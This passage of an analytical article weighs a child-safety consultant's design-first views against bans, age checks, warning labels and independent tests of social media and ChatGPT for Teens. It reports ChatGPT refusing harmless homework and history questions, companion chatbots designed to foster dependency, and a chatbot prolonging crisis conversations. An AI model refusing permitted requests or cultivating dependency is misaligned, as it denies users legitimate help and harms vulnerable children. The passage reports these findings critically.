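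Questions about privacy violations, fraud, hate speech or malware triggered no alerts, and questions about physical harm, pornography and health triggered them only some of the time. ChatGPT seldom gave inappropriate answers, but some euphemistic sexual material got through. It also refused harmless questions about anatomy homework, historical texts containing slurs, and how to avoid being hacked. A rule against sexual language can easily cause both kinds of mistake if the software relies too heavily on keywords.

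No child development specialist checked whether the questions sounded like ones real children would ask, and ChatGPT 5 judged most of the answers. Ersoz and colleagues see the missing alerts as a gap in protection but acknowledge that OpenAI may have left some subjects out on purpose. The researchers could see what the product did but not the rules behind it, which is the reverse of J's complaint about the Meta document. They therefore could not tell whether an alert had failed or OpenAI had never meant to send one.

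## Who should protect children: the firm's argument and its critics

J believes the company that designs a product should be mainly responsible for making it safe for children. She told Pondering AI that for 25 years two opposite camps had let companies avoid that responsibility. The "tech libertarians" say the internet is fine for children as it is. The other camp sees technology as the root of all evil and wants it out of children's lives, so neither camp asks companies to design better products.

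She also thinks keeping children away from AI only postpones the problem. They will need to use it as adults, and she doubts they will suddenly know how at 18. She would rather they learn to use these systems in stages, as they do with other parts of growing up.

### The baby-food comparison

J compares digital products to baby food. Parents choose which jar to buy, but they assume that none contains sawdust or poison, because someone has already set a minimum standard. Parents should likewise guide how their children use technology, but J thinks it unrealistic to hold them responsible for whether each product is safe. She told Navaroli that her slides for parents' workshops describe the best parental control as "a curious connected parent", since a child who is used to talking about the internet is more likely to ask for help.

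The comparison leaves out the legal limits and laboratory tests for contaminants that helped make baby food safe. People agree much less on what makes a chatbot unsafe, and a reply that comforts one child may harm another. J accepts part of this. She does not find it unreasonable that companies failed to act alone while society had no agreed standards, and she wants governments and civil society to help set the ground rules. When the Pondering AI host offered a different offline comparison, J remarked that people can find an analogy for any point they want to make, and her remark also applies to the baby food comparison.

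Robbie Torney heads AI assessments at the Youth AI Safety Institute, a testing body within Common Sense Media. On Common Sense Media's web page *Youth AI Safety Institute*, he also mentions baby food, but credits shared standards and independent testing as well as commitment from industry.

### Warning labels

In 2024 Vivek Murthy, then the US Surgeon General, called for a warning label on social media, as Popular Science reported in *Like cigarettes and alcohol, Surgeon General says social media needs warning labels*. J asked whether the label would have to be an essay. Her main objection was that a label leaves consumers to deal with the danger themselves. She said it may shame a company but gives it no real incentive to change the product. She added that society regulates access to fundamentally unsafe products instead of labeling them. Cigarettes don't fit that argument well, because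 US law both requires warnings on them and restricts who may buy them.

Some recent evidence suggests that warning labels may influence young people. Stanford University's *Warning labels could curb young people’s social media use* (2026) describes an online experiment in which 1,012 people aged 13 to 29 rated how much different messages discouraged them from using social media. Every warning scored higher than a control message about seat belts. Warnings about mental health in general, depression and anxiety scored highest, and nearly all the health warnings scored higher than a suggestion to take a break from the screen.

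The participants only said how they felt about the messages, and the researchers have not yet tested whether labels reduce use. The experiment also did not address J's main objection, which is about how companies behave. Four US states have passed label laws anyway, and California's takes effect in January 2027 unless the industry's legal challenge stops it.

### The knowledge gap and lawsuits

J's view that companies hold most of the expertise also shapes what she wants from regulators and courts. She told Navaroli that regulators tend to assume a company can easily interpret guidance and apply it to all its users. Her example is guidance on bullying from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, which she finds so broad that a company would have to restrict too much speech to be sure of complying. She also thinks the knowledge gap between companies and regulators is widening as AI develops.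 But a regulator that understands the industry may still choose a broad rule to stop companies from exploiting gaps in a narrow one.

J complains that press coverage of lawsuits concentrates on embarrassing documents and neglects what the court will make the company do. She says a fine is "a drop in the bucket" for a large company and could put a small one out of business. She wants lawyers to seek specific changes that would make products safer, which again requires someone who knows how the products work. She did not say which changes she would ask for.

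A large case has since ended partly in line with J's position. In the summer of 2026, Meta reached an $18 billion settlement with US states that also required changes to its platforms, according to *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (ABC News, 2026), a story written by the Associated Press. Meta then urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt some of the same standards. J hopes for this kind of wider effect, though Meta also has a commercial interest in its competitors facing the same limits. Experts told the Associated Press that the protections would not transfer easily to AI because young people use it differently.

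### Age assurance and encryption

J wants companies to use age assurance to adapt products to users' ages, whereas much of the public debate treats it as a way to keep children out. A company that knows a user's age can decide what to show, what to show with a warning and what to withhold. She considers it bad product and policy design if age checks cut teenagers off from information about health or sexuality, and she holds regulators partly responsible.

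*Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026), a technical assessment for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, similarly distinguishes "safer defaults" on general services such as chatbots from blocking access to services such as gambling. A chatbot can adapt to a person's behaviour over months of use. Young users also have less reason to cheat, provided the defaults do not spoil the product for them.

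That condition matters for Vys's advice because a 15-year-old who wants romantic role-play will notice when the product doesn't offer it. Withholding companion features therefore gives teenagers much the same motive to lie about their age as a ban does.

Age-appropriate design also depends on telling younger teenagers from older ones, which the technology does poorly. Estimating age from a face is unreliable close to the threshold. Identity documents are accurate, but many minors have none. Rescorla and colleagues expect companies to fall back on parents in many cases, although it is hard to verify that an adult is the child's parent. They conclude that no single method is enough, which supports J's advice to combine several.

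Rescorla and colleagues consider evasion a bigger problem than J does. She told Navaroli that critics make too much of a few hacks, since someone who attacks a system 500 times is not an ordinary teenager. She said the data showed wider success but did not cite any. Many of the methods Rescorla and colleagues describe take little skill. A virtual private network (VPN) can make users appear to be in a place that does not require checks, and an older friend can unlock a device. They think no system could stop every minor without also blocking large numbers of adults. Most systems now in use also require people to trust a checking company with their identity or an image of their face. More private designs exist, but few services use them.

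Privacy is also why J defends end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. Her alternative to reading messages is to catch risky contacts before a conversation starts. This could stop a stranger with a record on the platform, but it would be less effective against a relative or an adult with a new account.

Platforms also have to put such checks in place. Researchers from New York University and Northeastern University found that adult accounts on Snapchat could find and message teenagers without restriction, according to their summary in the Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing*.

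### The case for restricting access

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, makes the best-known case for keeping children off social media. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), he argues that smartphones and social media helped cause a rise in teenage anxiety and depression. He proposes no smartphones before high school and no social media before 16. Parents struggle to enforce these limits alone, because a child without an account is cut off from friends who have one. That pressure eases if everyone observes the same minimum age.

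J replies that children have to learn to use technology before they are adults. She also values the internet for giving a public voice to young people who would otherwise have had none. Her first point is a stronger objection to removing technology altogether than to Haidt's proposal, which leaves two years to learn between 16 and adulthood. Better design also does not relieve the pressure Haidt describes, since all the other children may still be using the safer app.

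Australia introduced a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts in December 2025. Platforms must take reasonable steps to refuse accounts to younger children and delete the ones they have, according to Deccan Herald's *Governments stepping in to create social media safety nets*. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, announced a similar plan and called social media a space children "were never meant to navigate alone". The UK government followed in 2026 with a package that also restricts romantic or sexual chatbots for under-18s. CCIA, a technology industry association, objected that blanket restrictions would push children towards riskier, unregulated services.

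J's charge that bans absolve companies is only partly right in Australia, where the law makes platforms responsible for compliance. Farrell reported in Quire's July 2026 issue that the government had introduced legislation to double the fines for noncompliance. But a platform that successfully excludes 15-year-olds has no reason to design anything better for them, which is J's complaint.

Others share this view. *We are giving Big Tech what they want* argues that bans take away children's rights, including political speech, over behaviour that companies' designs encouraged. *To protect kids online, don’t ban them from social media*, by the US privacy group EPIC, predicts that children will get back onto social media despite a ban and meet the same manipulative features. EPIC wants the law to regulate design, whereas Vys avoids public positions on bills.

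One of J's main points in an interview, Say Again?!'s *Social Media Bans are Not an Effective Solution*, is that bans do not work. Early results from Australia give her some support. University of Southampton's *Is a Social Media Ban for Under 16s a Panacea* describes children entering false ages, using fake profiles and, more rarely, using VPNs. *Most social media child safety features fail* (2026) cites an Australian study which found that companies were failing at the first step of checking ages. However, the Southampton article describes the ban's effect as still unclear after six months, and the ban may have affected children who did not evade it.

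The case for excluding minors from AI companions is that the products are meant to create attachment. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, said that companies design them to create emotional attachment and dependency, according to *New report finds AI companion chatbots ‘failing the most basic tests’*. His organization concluded that no minor should use them. If Steyer is right, a company could not remove the danger without also removing what makes the product a companion.

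J considers such calls premature and warned Navaroli that they could produce laws that courts debate endlessly while children are no safer. In practice she and Steyer are closer than this suggests, because Vys advises companies to keep companion features from younger users. Character.AI also moved closer to Steyer's position when it decided to end open-ended chats for minors.

### Whether existing protections work

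J told Pondering AI that child safety on social media and games had improved more in the past five years than in the 20 before. LSE's *More work needed for regulation to drive systemic change* cites research that found regulation had driven 128 changes at Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat between 2017 and 2024. Many were default settings, such as private accounts for teenagers. This supports both J's claim of progress and her view that companies need ground rules from outside.

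The safety features that companies announce may not work. *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (2025) examined 352 press releases and blog posts from major platforms and found discrepancies between the claimed and potential effectiveness of their safety features.

The study that exposed Snapchat's open messaging is the most thorough check of the companies' claims. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern, and her colleagues used fake teenage and adult accounts to test 86 advertised features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. The Heat Initiative, a non-profit, supported the work, which ran from December 2025 to June 2026, according to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online*. To pass, a feature had to work as the company claimed and be something a child would realistically see or use.

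Only 35 features passed. Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* divides the 51 failures into nine missing features, 34 broken ones and eight that were too hard to find. Every safeguard against bullying failed on all four platforms. Instagram is supposed to ask users to reconsider an abusive comment, but no prompt appeared when one test account clearly bullied another. TikTok suggested "how to pretend to eat your food" to an account that had searched for eating-disorder content. Many filters relied on lists of banned words, so a misspelling could defeat them. Egypt Independent reported that Instagram's search bar suggested such misspellings.

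TikTok said its own review had confirmed that its features were working as intended. YouTube replied that 84% of parents who had used its supervised accounts agreed the tools gave them confidence, but parents' confidence does not show that the tools work. The researchers applied a strict standard, counting a working feature as a failure if it was hidden in the settings. They tested features and did not measure how many children came to harm.

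Fairplay's *Instagram Teen Accounts fail to protect children* reported similar results from a 2025 test, in which only eight of 47 Instagram safety tools worked fully. J had left Meta before either test, so the results cannot be used to judge her work there. But Instagram can afford far more specialists than most companies, and its protections still failed, which shows that expertise inside a company is not enough to protect children.

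The features that passed support J's approach. Edelson's main lesson was that making the safest experience the default works very well, as when Instagram sets new teenage accounts to private. Removing risky features also worked well for the youngest users. For example, TikTok's version for under-13s does not let them comment or send messages. This excludes children from some features but not from the whole product.

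ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI announced in August 2026, resembles what J recommends. The mode has extra protections and turns on automatically for users known or suspected to be under 18. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, welcomed separate, age-appropriate experiences in principle but wanted proof that this one works.

In October their organization published its results, based on more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rates the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play. But when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, they received no alerts. The chatbot also kept inviting users to continue talking during a crisis,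 although it had largely dropped the follow-up questions that often prolong a chat.

Age assurance also failed, and an adapted product cannot protect a child whom the company treats as an adult. OpenAI says ChatGPT can estimate age from how someone uses it. But the Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* found that testers who had registered as adults never reached the teen mode over many days, even after they said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

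OpenAI disputed the findings and said the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). The missing alerts are hard to dismiss because Ersoz and colleagues had found similar gaps in ChatGPT's earlier parental controls. Tom Siegel, who runs the Institute, told NPR that teenagers should not use ChatGPT "at this point" (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026). Someone who shares J's belief in design can therefore still want to keep children off a particular product until it passes outside tests.

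### Whether safe design drives growth

J says the biggest misconception in her field is that safety by design blocks growth. She argues that people keep using a service for longer if they feel safe there, even if each visit is shorter because the product encourages them to take a break. Adults often do not want to share a chat room with 10-year-olds either, so separate spaces can please both groups.

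These reasons are plausible, but J offers little evidence for them. She told Pondering AI that the market had provided "significant evidence" over the years, but she cited none and conceded that lasting loyalty was "really difficult to quantify". Her one concrete case was the product manager who could admit children after a few small changes, and she did not say whether the product then grew.

The experience of Roblox, a games platform popular with children, suggests that protections can drive users away, at least at first. Roblox introduced accounts for different age groups and checks users' ages with a face scan. Farrell reported that it had lost about 20 million daily users in six months, and attributed the loss to frustration with the checks. A student's news summary is weak evidence for the cause, and six months is too short to test a claim about lifelong customers. Still, if safety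 reliably paid for itself, companies would probably have made more of those 128 changes before regulators pushed them.

### The conflict of interest

Companies pay Vys to improve their products, so the firm benefits when people believe that better design can solve the problem. J's argument about growth is also a sales argument, and while making it she recommended that listeners talk to Vys. Her preference for design changes over fines also suits her clients. She says that most companies want to do the right thing.

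But she doesn't simply hold the views that would bring in the most money. She opposes bans, even though they create work for a firm that advises on age assurance. She also puts the main burden of protecting children on the companies that might hire her, rather than on parents.

Her years at Google, Twitter and Meta created the conflict, but they also account for much of her usefulness. Someone who has worked on these systems knows to ask what happens after a filter detects a breach. Outsiders can also discover a great deal, as Edelson's team did with test accounts, but they cannot see why a feature failed or what it would take to fix it.

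An organisation can take money from industry and still make useful judgements. The Youth AI Safety Institute also takes industry money, and it told teenagers not to use the most popular chatbot. It named the product and published its findings, so OpenAI could dispute them and other researchers can repeat the tests. J has described her firm's chatbot tests without naming the products, so outsiders have to rely on her judgement.
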